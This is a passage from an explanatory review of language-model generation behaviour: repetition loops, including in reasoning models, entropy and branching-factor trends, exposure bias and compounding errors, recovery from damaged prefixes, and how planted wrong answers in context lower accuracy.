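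Attention can also explain why the probability levels off. Suppose a ten-token sentence repeats after 100 tokens of other text, and a head's attention logit is 4 higher for each matching position than for any other. With one match, that position gets 33% of the attention. Five matches together get 65% and 20 get 80%, all supporting the same next token. But every repetition adds nine positions that don't match, so the matches' combined share can't exceed 86%.

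Training can reverse the effect. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that was lowest when each repetition was half as probable as the one before. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%. Predictions on real text improved slightly, so the model could predict well without the tendency to loop.

### Loops in reasoning models

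Loops became less common as models and instruction data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models from 2025 on problems from AIME, a maths contest for high-school students. The paper counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times.

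All nine models looped under greedy decoding, and they looped less at higher temperatures. Within a family, smaller models looped more. The looping rate was 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 37% for the 32-billion version. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned from text written by the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. A student model that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the researchers conclude that errors in learning are a main cause.

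Hard problems make loops more likely. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it.

To see how learning errors cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers to find a path through a branching graph. In the training examples, each step moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. At the junction, a model that hadn't learned which of the five branches was right would give each a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Returning to the start would be the most likely step, even though the training examples favoured progress. Under greedy decoding, the trained transformer mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only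 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random.

Reasoning text contains many easy steps, such as restating the problem or starting again. When the next step of a proof is hard to identify, the model may split its probability among many candidates, so "Wait, let me go back" can be more likely than any one of them.

Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In another version of the task, all five branches were equally good, but the transformer gave them slightly uneven probabilities and ranked the same branch first on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. With greedy decoding, it therefore kept exploring the same dead ends and reached the goal 44% of the time, compared with about 99% with sampling. The second-ranked branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked branch, so copying earlier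 choices can't fully explain these persistent preferences.

Once a loop has started, the model's growing confidence makes the loop harder to leave. In two looping responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the top token looked normal when the loop began and then rose towards 1. The graph experiments suggest that such a rise depends on the training data. When one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 with each visit, but without those examples it stayed roughly constant.

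A calculation shows why so few examples are enough. Suppose one text in 1,000 is an endless loop, and that in all other text a sentence repeats the one before it 0.02% of the time, the rate Xu and colleagues found in Wikipedia articles. After one repetition, the chance that the text is a loop is 83%. After two, it is above 99.99%.

A higher temperature helps a model leave a loop but doesn't correct what it has learned. In a version of the first graph task that included some exploration, the model took 67 steps on average at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would have needed 25. The small OpenThinker3 models also wrote longer responses than their teacher, even at temperatures where they rarely looped.

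### Both directions in one model

In *Mirostat* (2020), Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues showed that text from the same model can become more or less predictable as it grows, depending on the sampling settings. They had the smallest GPT-2 continue a passage for 900 tokens, ten times per setting, and tracked the average surprise of the generated tokens, using the model's probabilities before truncation. With a small *k* or *p*, surprise fell as the text grew, and the text became repetitive. With a large *k* or *p*, surprise rose and the text became incoherent. At intermediate settings, surprise settled at a steady level, as it did in the human continuation.

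In one set of examples, GPT-2 continued a passage about Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. One continuation, sampled at *p* = 0.4, repeated a sentence about a cipher and averaged 1.0 nats per token. Another, sampled without truncation, averaged 4.4 nats per token and changed the subject to extraterrestrial intelligence and the Birmingham police. The human original averaged 3.7.

Surprise fell even though the truncation rule, which favors likely tokens, stayed the same throughout each text, so the model's predictions must have become more concentrated. Each chosen token becomes part of the next prefix, so a predictable token tends to make the text more repetitive, and an unlikely one can make it less familiar.

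The Mirostat algorithm uses this feedback to keep surprise near a target. It lowers *k* after a token more surprising than the target and raises *k* after a less surprising one. This kept surprise steady over all 900 tokens. Repetition depended mostly on the level of surprise and very little on the sampling rule. Repeated sentences nearly vanished when surprise was above about 1.7 nats per token.

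### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found a decline in modern models even without obvious loops. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

*B* = exp( (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₙ) / *n* ).

The branching factor is the number of equally likely options that would produce the same average uncertainty. For example, an average entropy of 1.39 nats means a branching factor of 4. The researchers sampled 50 outputs per prompt at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9, and computed the entropy of the truncated distribution. The prompts included exam questions, news headlines, story plots and random strings.

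In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the branching factor usually fell as the output grew, in both base and post-trained models. Overall, it was two to five times higher in base models. The gap was largest at the start of the output, where the branching factor could be about 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a post-trained one (2.5 and 0.2 nats of entropy).

At a branching factor of 1.2, there are few likely tokens to sample from, so changing the sampling rule has little effect. When Yang and colleagues moved from their most conservative sampling setting to their loosest, the post-trained Llama 3 70B's accuracy on science and maths questions fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%, while the base model's fell from 78.0% to 63.5%.

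The branching factor also fell after random strings, which have no topic or task to narrow the options. The researchers also replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped at that point and then generally fell again, in both base and post-trained models. They conclude that models narrow their predictions as they condition on their own text, and that post-training lowers the starting level and speeds up the early decline.

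The experiment shows that the decline isn't specific to post-training and that unexpected text can undo it for a while. But it doesn't show that the model's own text is necessary for the decline. As the model continues, ordinary text builds up after the random block, and predictions might sharpen in the same way if a person had written that text. The paper doesn't report a comparison with human text in the same positions, which would separate the two explanations.

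### Why the studies disagree

Cao and colleagues found that entropy rose in base models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, while Yang and colleagues found that it usually fell. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Cao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Basu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Base | Base and post-trained | GPT-2 base |
| Prefix | 128 tokens of human text, sometimes with a prompt | Task prompts | A passage of human text |
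| Sampling | No truncation | Top-p at 0.9 | Top-k and top-p, strict to loose |
| Length in tokens | Up to 1,024 | Up to 1,024 for stories | 900 |
| Measure | Entropy, full distribution | Entropy after truncation | Surprise, full distribution |
| Trend | Rises | Usually falls | Falls if strict, rises if loose |

Post-training can't explain the disagreement, because the branching factor fell in base models too. Length probably can't either, since both studies include stories of up to about 1,000 tokens.

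The sampling rule is the best-supported explanation. In GPT-2, changing only the truncation setting reversed the trend. A top-p of 0.9 is also plausibly strict enough for generated text to become more predictable. With GPT-2 Large, a top-p of 0.95 gave text about as predictable as human writing, so text at 0.9 would probably be more predictable than human writing. The threshold could differ for Llama models.

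The choice of measure may add to the difference, because entropy after truncation ignores the tail of the distribution. Suppose that early in a text, four tokens have a probability of 0.24 each and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.04. Later, two tokens have 0.45 each and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.10. The full entropy rises from 1.78 to 1.87 nats. But top-p truncation at 0.9 keeps only the four most likely tokens early on and the two most likely later, so the branching factor falls from 4 to 2.

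The studies also start measuring at different points. The branching factor covers the first tokens of an answer, when its format and topic may still be open. Cao and colleagues began measuring after 128 tokens of real text, which had already settled much of the format and topic. Neither study compared the same Llama base model with and without truncation, using the same prompts and measure, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

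### Is certainty inside a loop overconfidence?

A model that assigns 99% probability to the next word of a loop may be right, given the prefix. When a sentence has occurred 50 times in a row on a web page, the most likely continuation is the same sentence again. Greedy decoding always picks the model's most likely token, so the generated text will match the prediction whether or not the 99% is well calibrated. A fair test of calibration compares the model's probabilities with what follows similar repetitions in real text.

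The sampling rule can keep generated text in a loop even when the model's predictions are accurate. Suppose that once a passage in real text starts repeating, it has a 98% chance of continuing at each repetition, and the model predicts exactly that. At temperature 1, the generated text has a 13% chance of still being in the loop after 100 more repetitions. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of continuing at each repetition to 99.96%, and the chance of still being in the loop after 100 more to 96%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely continuation, so it never leaves the loop.

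A student model's predictions can be checked against its teacher's. Pipis and colleagues took a response from the student OpenThinker3-1.5B that was about to enter its final loop, and sampled 50 continuations each from the student and its teacher at temperature 1. GPT-5 classified 32 of the teacher's continuations as containing an insight needed to solve the problem, but only eight of the student's. The student therefore gave too little probability to making progress at that point, before the repetition could have justified confidence that the text would keep repeating.

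The difference between the teacher and the student can shrink later in a loop. When given a prefix in which another of the student's responses had already repeated itself several times, the teacher also got stuck in all five greedy continuations. At temperature 1, 42 of the teacher's 50 continuations made progress, compared with 27 of the student's.

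## Do errors in a prefix compound, or does the model recover?

When sampled at temperature 1, OpenThinker3's teacher usually broke out of a loop that its student had generated, so a bad prefix doesn't always ruin the text that follows. But there are two well-known arguments that errors will accumulate as a text gets longer.

### Two arguments for compounding

One argument that errors compound comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's decisions, such as a driver's steering. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that the program's decisions affect which situations it meets next. A car that drifts towards the kerb soon has a view of the road that the expert never had. Teacher forcing has the same weakness because it trains a language model to continue prefixes written by people, who play the role of the expert.

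Suppose a program has a chance ε of going wrong at each step, and every step from its first mistake onwards is bad. A mistake at the first of *T* steps costs *T* bad steps, a mistake at the second costs *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

ε · (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε · *T*(*T* + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001, this gives about 5 bad steps out of 100 and about 500 out of 1,000. The exact figure for the longer task is 368, because a program that never recovers can go off course only once. If the program recovered right after each mistake, the figures would be 0.1 and 1. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the extra loss also grows with the square of the task's length.

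Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) add that ignoring this problem often leads to poor performance in practice. The usual remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the program reaches, which can make the total error grow only in proportion to length. For a language model, this would mean having people continue its flawed drafts.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a simpler argument about language models in 2023. If each token has a chance *e* of making an answer wrong, and no later token can repair it, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance. LeCun was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* (2025).

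### Which assumptions matter

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether its assumptions hold for real systems. People usually state the argument for independent errors, and LeCun has called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

The formula actually needs less than independence. For any model, the chance of *n* correct tokens in a row is

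(1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *eₙ*),

where *eₜ* is the chance of an error at step *t* if everything before it is correct. This equals (1 − *e*)ⁿ whenever the error rate is constant on correct prefixes, even if one error makes others more likely. The argument therefore depends on that constant rate and on the assumption that no error can be undone.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the constant rate. They divide a text into *k* key tokens, which depend on distant context or outside knowledge, and *n* − *k* easier ones:

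P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)ᵏ · (1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

By one estimate, about 9% of tokens are key, which makes 90 key tokens in a text of 1,000. If each has a 1% chance of error and the easy tokens have none, the whole text is correct about 40% of the time.

How fast this figure falls in longer texts depends on how *k* grows. If *k* stayed at 9% of the tokens, the chance of a correct text would still fall exponentially, reaching 0.01% at 10,000 tokens, 900 of them key tokens. If *k* grew with the square root of length, the chance at 10,000 tokens would be about 6%, and if *k* stopped growing at 90, the chance would stay at 40%. Arbuzov and colleagues expect *k* to grow more slowly than the text, but they describe their account as a synthesis of other work and haven't fitted it to data.

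The assumption that errors are final is easier to challenge. In a 2023 comment on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the writer Gwern pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can write a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls within one text.

Even a modest chance of recovery limits how much of a long text is off track. If a text goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step and gets back on track with probability 0.1, the share of steps it spends off track levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 9%. Without recovery, nearly every text would eventually go off track and stay there.

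Recent formal work still often leaves out recovery. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that adding tokens never brings an output closer to the reference. That assumption is reasonable when the score counts wrong tokens, but not when only the last line of a solution matters.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) also lets earlier errors raise the chance of later ones. If the chance of failure on a clean prefix is *q* and a coefficient *c* measures the influence of earlier errors, the chance of failure at step *t* is about *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹. With *q* = 0.1% and *c* = 0.01, this chance is 0.27% at step 100 and 2% at step 300. The paper offers the formula only as an intuition and doesn't estimate *c* for any model.

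### A guarantee for real prefixes

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that minimising the ordinary next-token loss can be enough to make a model's continuations realistic over many tokens. They give the model the start of a real document and let it write the next *k* tokens. A distinguisher is a program that reads the prefix and the *k* tokens after it, and tries to tell whether those tokens came from the model or the document. Under the theorem's conditions, no distinguisher below a chosen size can do much better than chance.

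The proof uses any successful distinguisher to improve the model. Suppose a distinguisher flags generated continuations more often than real ones, by a margin of α on average. Making the flagged continuations less likely then lowers the log loss by at least α²/(4*k*) nats per token. If a slightly larger network could make this correction but its loss is lower by less than this amount, no such distinguisher can exist. With *k* = 100 and α = 0.1, the amount is only 0.000025 nats per token.

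The network's size grows polynomially with *k* and doesn't depend on the document's length, so Cao and Vempala present the theorem as an answer to accumulated error. The theorem applies to recurrent networks and assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss. The bound on the network's computing time grows faster than exponentially with *k*.

The guarantee is an average over prefixes from the training distribution, and the model never continues more than *k* tokens of its own text. If one real prefix in a million led to complete nonsense, the average would change by at most a millionth. To cover an entire generated document, *k* would have to equal the document's length, and the network would have to grow accordingly. The theorem therefore limits how often a very well-trained model goes wrong soon after real text, but not what it does after going wrong.

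### Continuing scrambled text

Experiments can test recovery directly by giving a model damaged prefixes. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer base transformer on Wikipedia articles and sampled from it without truncation. The model continued four kinds of prefix, each more than 100 tokens long: real text, its own text, real text with the words shuffled, and random words.

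The continuations of real and self-generated text looked about equally good. After the shuffled words of an article about an air force officer, the model wrote fairly normal sentences about wing commanders and squadron victories. After random words, it still formed recognisable sentences, but they made less sense. One was about a politician who "had died that same day of mild cancer of the left foot". This transformer was far more robust than the smoothed n-gram model that Hewitt and colleagues tested, which never recovered after a single stray token.

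He and colleagues then measured exposure bias with two ratios:

- EB-M compares the quality of the continuations. It divides the score after real prefixes by the score after the model's own. One such score is BLEU, which counts short word sequences that also occur in real text.
- EB-C compares errors in the next-token distribution. It divides the average distance from the true distribution after the model's own prefixes by the same distance after real ones.

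A ratio of 1 means that self-generated prefixes do no harm. Because nobody knows the true distribution for natural text, the researchers treated the large transformer as the truth when they measured EB-C, and trained a smaller one on text it had generated. They also computed both ratios with shuffled prefixes in place of self-generated ones. The results for prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens were:

| Prefix compared with real text | EB-M (BLEU) | EB-C |
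|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0.998 to 1.003 | 1.011 to 1.027 |
| Shuffled real text | 1.059 to 1.102 | 1.869 to 1.886 |

Self-generated prefixes therefore made the predictions only 1% to 3% worse, and the effect didn't grow with length. Shuffled prefixes did much more harm, but both ratios fell as the model wrote more text of its own after the shuffled prefix.

Human raters also found little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations 0.02 to 0.04 points lower after self-generated prefixes than after real ones. They rated how well the continuations fitted the context 0.11 to 0.13 points lower, partly because the self-generated context was worse.

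The researchers use a language of two letters, A and B, to explain why the effect might be small. The two letters are equally common at the start of a text. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and predicts badly after A but perfectly after B. Its average error is then 1.8 times as large on its own prefixes as on real ones. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a letter the model generates often is usually one it saw often in training, along with many examples of what follows.

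This reasoning doesn't rule out occasional failures, which an average can hide. If 1% of self-generated prefixes were as harmful as shuffled text and the rest did no harm, EB-C would be about 1.01. The prefixes were also short. In the study by Braverman and colleagues, by step 700 GPT-2's entropy had reached 0.94 nats above its log loss on human text. If entropy rises steadily, as the rare-token model predicts, the increase would be less than 0.1 nats after 60 tokens.

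The EB-C ratio of 1.88 shows that the two networks' predictions differ much more after shuffled text than after normal text. It doesn't show which prediction is more sensible. The large transformer gives a definite prediction after any prefix, but it was also extrapolating after shuffled text.

### A contrary result

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, using a small one-layer LSTM trained on news sentences. The model completed real sentence openings of different lengths at a temperature of 0.5. Its BLEU scores fell as the openings got longer, and fell more for openings from the test set than for those from the training set. The researchers take this as evidence of exposure bias. Models also trained on feedback about their own output started with lower scores, but their scores fell less as the openings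 got longer.

Human writers wrote all of these openings, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of self-generated text. He and colleagues criticise this kind of comparison because poor generalisation alone can make a model do worse on new text than on training text. The LSTM results show that unfamiliar prefixes can hurt a small model, and that longer ones can hurt more. They don't contradict the finding that a larger model does almost as well after its own text as after real text.

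### When a wrong start wins

A translation model predicts each word from the original sentence and the part of the translation it has already written. If the original sentence is unfamiliar, the model can rely too much on its own earlier words. Wang and Sennrich tested this in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) with transformers trained to translate German medical texts into English. The test sentences came from medical texts and also from IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles.

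The researchers counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the original. This happened in 1% to 2% of sentences in medicine and 33% to 35% in the other domains. For example, one model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". It also translated a warning against listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", which is the kind of warning found on medicine packets.

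To see why, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability the model gave each word in the correct translations and in random medical sentences of the same length. For source sentences from the unfamiliar domains, the model gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translation only in the first few words. After that, the probabilities were about the same for both.

The penalty for a wrong translation therefore stops growing. Suppose the model gives each of the first three correct words a probability of 0.5, and each of the first three words of an unrelated sentence 0.2. The correct sentence is then about 16 times as likely. If all later words are equally likely in both sentences, the ratio is still about 16 after 20 words. If the original sentence instead gave the correct translation an advantage of 0.5 nats on each of the other 17 words, the ratio would be about 77,000.

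The comparison may understate how much the original matters, because the random sentences came from the medical domain the model was trained on. They can score well even if the original still has some influence, since the correct translations use words that are less common in the training data.

A wider search made hallucinations more common. Without label smoothing, the rate was 28% when the model kept only the best partial translation at each step, 35% when it kept four and 37% when it kept 50. A wider search is more likely to keep an unrelated sentence despite its improbable opening, and after that the sentence's probability falls little further behind that of the correct one. On medical sentences, the first correct words had a much larger advantage in probability, so the search rarely kept unrelated sentences.

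Wang and Sennrich then fine-tuned the models with minimum risk training, in which the model generates several translations and training raises the probability of those that score well against a human translation. This lowered the hallucination rate outside medicine from 35% to 29% for models without label smoothing, and from 33% to 26% for models with it. Translation quality on medical texts hardly changed, so testing only on text like the training data would not have revealed the benefit. Most hallucinations remained, which suggests that exposure bias is only part of the cause.

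Wang and Sennrich's models wrote grammatical English, and so did He and colleagues' transformer soon after a shuffled prefix. A model can become fluent again and still get the meaning wrong. In translation, a fluent but wrong beginning may do more lasting harm than an obviously broken one, because familiar phrases make a wrong continuation likely.

### Stray tokens in reasoning

Reasoning models sometimes write an isolated token that makes no sense. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases in a post-trained reasoning model from Zyphra. While counting brackets in a puzzle, for instance, the model would write a single unrelated Chinese or Ethiopic character and then go on counting.

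The researchers flagged a token if it was rare and its log-probability was at least 2 nats below that of a uniform prediction. With a vocabulary of 262,272 tokens, this limit is a probability of about 5 in 10 million. Each flagged token is extremely unlikely, but if every token in the vocabulary were exactly at the limit, their probabilities would add up to exp(−2), or about 14%.

Entropy rose sharply at the flagged positions. The three most likely tokens had a median combined probability of about 0.7, and the top one was a sensible continuation, often "the". The stray token came from the long tail, as in Hewitt and colleagues' account of smoothing. Entropy was already higher than usual before the stray token appeared, perhaps because the model was working on a hard problem.

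After a stray token, the text mostly continued as if the token weren't there. This is good evidence that one bad token needn't ruin a modern model's later output, but it can't show how often models recover, because Washbourne and colleagues define these episodes as brief and recoverable, which excludes lasting breakdowns. They also stopped generation around the flagged tokens when they collected the probabilities, so those recordings can't show slower effects.

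Stray tokens can still do harm during reinforcement learning. If a response reaches the right answer, training reinforces its tokens, including any nonsense, so the model may then produce more nonsense.

Truncation almost entirely prevents this. Min-p sampling, a form of truncation, removes tokens whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. In the most degraded version of the model that the researchers tested, a min-p threshold of 10⁻⁵ reduced the share of responses containing a flagged token from 19.9% to 0.1%.

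### Why recent text can be enough

A model can recover more easily if it doesn't need the damaged part of the prefix. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much recent text a prediction requires. They first showed three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only the last 32 tokens of passages from stories, news, government reports and other documents, which were up to 7,000 tokens long. They then added earlier text until the model ranked the true next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 above that of the runner-up.

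For 75% to 80% of the passages, the last 96 tokens were enough to predict the next token. So once a model has written about 100 clean tokens, most of its confident predictions may no longer depend on the text before those tokens. This would explain why the harm from shuffled text faded as He and colleagues' model kept writing.

The figure applies only to tokens that the model could predict correctly and confidently with the full text, which leaves out many of the harder ones. Vakilian and colleagues also measured how much recent text the model needs to produce nearly the same distribution as it does with the whole passage, a measure that doesn't depend on the true next token. Short contexts were still often enough under a loose standard of similarity, but many predictions needed much more of the passage under a strict one. Older text can therefore affect the probabilities even when it doesn't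 change the top choice.

Hiding old text is different from damaging it. The experiment shows that recent text often contains enough information, but a model may still attend to errors further back if they remain in its context. In a repetition loop, the recent text is itself the problem, so a short context makes recovery harder.

### When errors fade and when they persist

These experiments suggest that an error fades when later predictions don't depend on it and the model can still produce clean text to continue from, as with a stray character in a chain of reasoning. An error persists when later text builds on it, as when a wrong number enters a calculation. It can also persist when it starts a familiar pattern and the rest of the prefix provides too little evidence for a different continuation, as in the translations of unfamiliar sentences.

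*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle errors that later steps build on. Each of seven post-trained models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. Another model then planted a mistake, for example by moving a decimal point, and the first model continued at a temperature of 0.2 with top-p at 0.8. In a second version, each model continued an altered opening from a different model. The table shows the percentage of grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset that four of the models answered correctly.

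| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

For the smallest model, LeCun's assumption that errors are final was nearly true. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, usually recovered. Llama 3.3 70B isn't a reasoning model, but it sometimes corrected a number that didn't match the problem. The problem statement was still in the prefix, so the models could check their work against a reliable source.

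QwQ, another reasoning model, recovered much less often when a different model had written the prefix. Silver and colleagues found that it started checking its work only if the style of the earlier text encouraged it to. The familiarity of the prefix therefore affected recovery separately from the error itself.

A model may notice planted mistakes more easily than its own, because it would have been unlikely to write the planted ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that, without outside feedback, the weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their own wrong answers as the strongest model did. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer simple slips, so their remaining errors are deeper and harder to correct.

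## How do wrong answers in the context change the next answer?

In the experiments on planted mistakes, the error was in a solution the model was still writing. A prefix can also contain complete wrong answers, such as earlier replies in a chat or a suggestion from the user. Although this text is fluent and normally formatted, the model's next answers can become both less accurate and more consistent.

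### Repeating a wrong answer

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested seven post-trained open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on GPQA, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. They invented a chat history in which the user asked the same question several times, the assistant gave the same randomly chosen wrong option each time, and the user never objected. They then asked the question again, sampled 50 answers, and computed the entropy of the choices, which can be at most 2 bits with four options. The table shows averages over 50 questions for three of the models.

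| Planted answer | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.892 | 0.642 | 1.159 |
| Wrong, twice | 0.645 | 0.178 | 0.997 |
| Wrong, ten times | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.479 |
| Correct, ten times | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.340 |
| Wrong, once, from the user | 0.903 | 0.032 | 0.635 |

We would see an average of 0.003 bits if just one of Gemma's 2,500 answers differed from its other answers to the same question.

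After ten repetitions, between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong choices were the planted option, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. Correct planted answers lowered entropy about as much as wrong ones, so low entropy here shows only that an answer has been repeated.

A single wrong suggestion from the user lowered entropy in six of the seven models. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, whose entropy rose slightly. Only 35% of its wrong choices matched the suggestion, which is close to chance, so the suggestion seems to have had little influence on which option it chose.

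These figures describe final choices, not next-token distributions. If 50 differently worded responses all end in B, the answer entropy is zero, even if the next-token distributions had high entropy at many points in the responses. The paper also gives the sampling temperature as 0.1 in one place and 1.0 in another. If one option's logit is 0.5 higher than that of its only serious alternative, the model picks it 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at 0.1. The absolute levels are therefore hard to interpret, but the steady fall with more repetitions is still informative.

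Planted errors also lowered accuracy. Qwen3 4B answered 40.9% of the GPQA questions correctly with a clean prompt, 22.2% after one planted error and 15.2% after five, which is worse than guessing. On ARC, a set of easier school science questions, its accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 95.2%, while that of Gemma 2 2B, a weaker model, fell from 85.7% to 50.1%.

Nam and colleagues conclude that a model's initial competence does little to protect it from planted errors, because its accuracy on a question before the errors hardly predicted its accuracy afterwards. This conclusion fits the small models after many repetitions better than some larger ones. On a set of spatial reasoning problems, the correlation between accuracy before and after the errors was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.13 for GPT-4.1. After two planted errors, GPT-4.1's accuracy on these problems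 fell from 45.6% to 16.6%, while Sonnet's fell from 84.6% to 79.3%.

### Wrong drafts in reasoning models

Reasoning models can check an answer before they use it, which should make them harder to mislead. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on eight tasks covering maths, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. It used problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, and put one or two of those models' wrong solutions in the prompt. The models being tested were told to check each solution, give a verdict on it and then write a correct one. The paper sampled 16 responses per problem, at temperatures of 0.6 or 1.0 for the open models.

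On maths, one wrong draft typically lowered the open models' accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-5 lost much less than GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from the same developer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems from AIME and HMMT, two high-school maths contests.

| Contest | GPT-5, no draft | GPT-5, one wrong draft | GPT-OSS-20B, no draft | GPT-OSS-20B, one wrong draft |
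|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 51.9 | 17.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 51.9 | 18.8 |
| HMMT 2024 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 40.2 | 13.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

Each row covers only 10 to 21 problems, so GPT-5's small changes are uncertain.

Much of GPT-OSS-20B's drop in maths accuracy came from the instruction to check the draft. Without that instruction, it still solved 46.6% of the AIME 2025 problems when the prompt contained a wrong draft. But its accuracy on GPQA fell from 47.0% to 26.7% even without the instruction, and several other models did about as badly without the instruction as with it.

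Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to see what the models took from the drafts. In this game, the player combines four numbers to make 24. One can draw each solution as a tree of operations and count the changes needed to turn one tree into another. For example, with the numbers 8, 4, 3 and 1, the wrong draft (8 + 4) × (3 + 1) makes 48. Changing the last plus to a minus makes 24, so the draft is one change away from this correct solution.

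The models wrote solutions closer to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they started from scratch. This held even when the prompt no longer said that they could reuse sound ideas from the draft. The models therefore seem to pick up the structure of a solution as well as its final answer. As the example shows, staying close to a draft isn't always a mistake.

Compared with leaving a wrong draft unlabelled, telling the model that the draft was wrong raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 32B's accuracy was 54.8% with no draft, 31.3% with an unlabelled wrong draft, and 46.9% when the prompt said repeatedly that the draft's answer was incorrect. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was 66.8% with no draft, 55.3% with the unlabelled draft, and 34.1% with the repeated warning.

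On MMLU, five of the six models in this test did better with a draft answer labelled as wrong than with no draft. The label rules out one of the four options, which would raise a random guesser's accuracy from 25% to 33%. A model that only matches its no-draft accuracy therefore hasn't fully recovered from seeing the wrong draft. On GPQA, which also has four options, all six models stayed below their no-draft accuracy.

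A model can also do badly after correctly judging a draft to be wrong. In that case, GPT-OSS-20B solved 28.5% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 51.9% with no draft. Nemotron 7B, an open model from Nvidia, improved on AIME 2025, from 67.8% with no draft to 83.1% after a correct judgment. Counting only the responses with correct judgments probably favours easier problems, which may explain some of Nemotron's gain but makes GPT-OSS-20B's drop more notable.

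### Mistakes that the model can't copy

In both studies, the wrong answer in the context was to the same question the model had to answer, so the model could copy it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task where every turn has a new answer. The prompt gave 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn the user named a word, and the model added its value to a running total. If the total was 57 and the next word was worth −31, the right reply was 26. The researchers scored each update against the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake didn't make every later reply count as an error.

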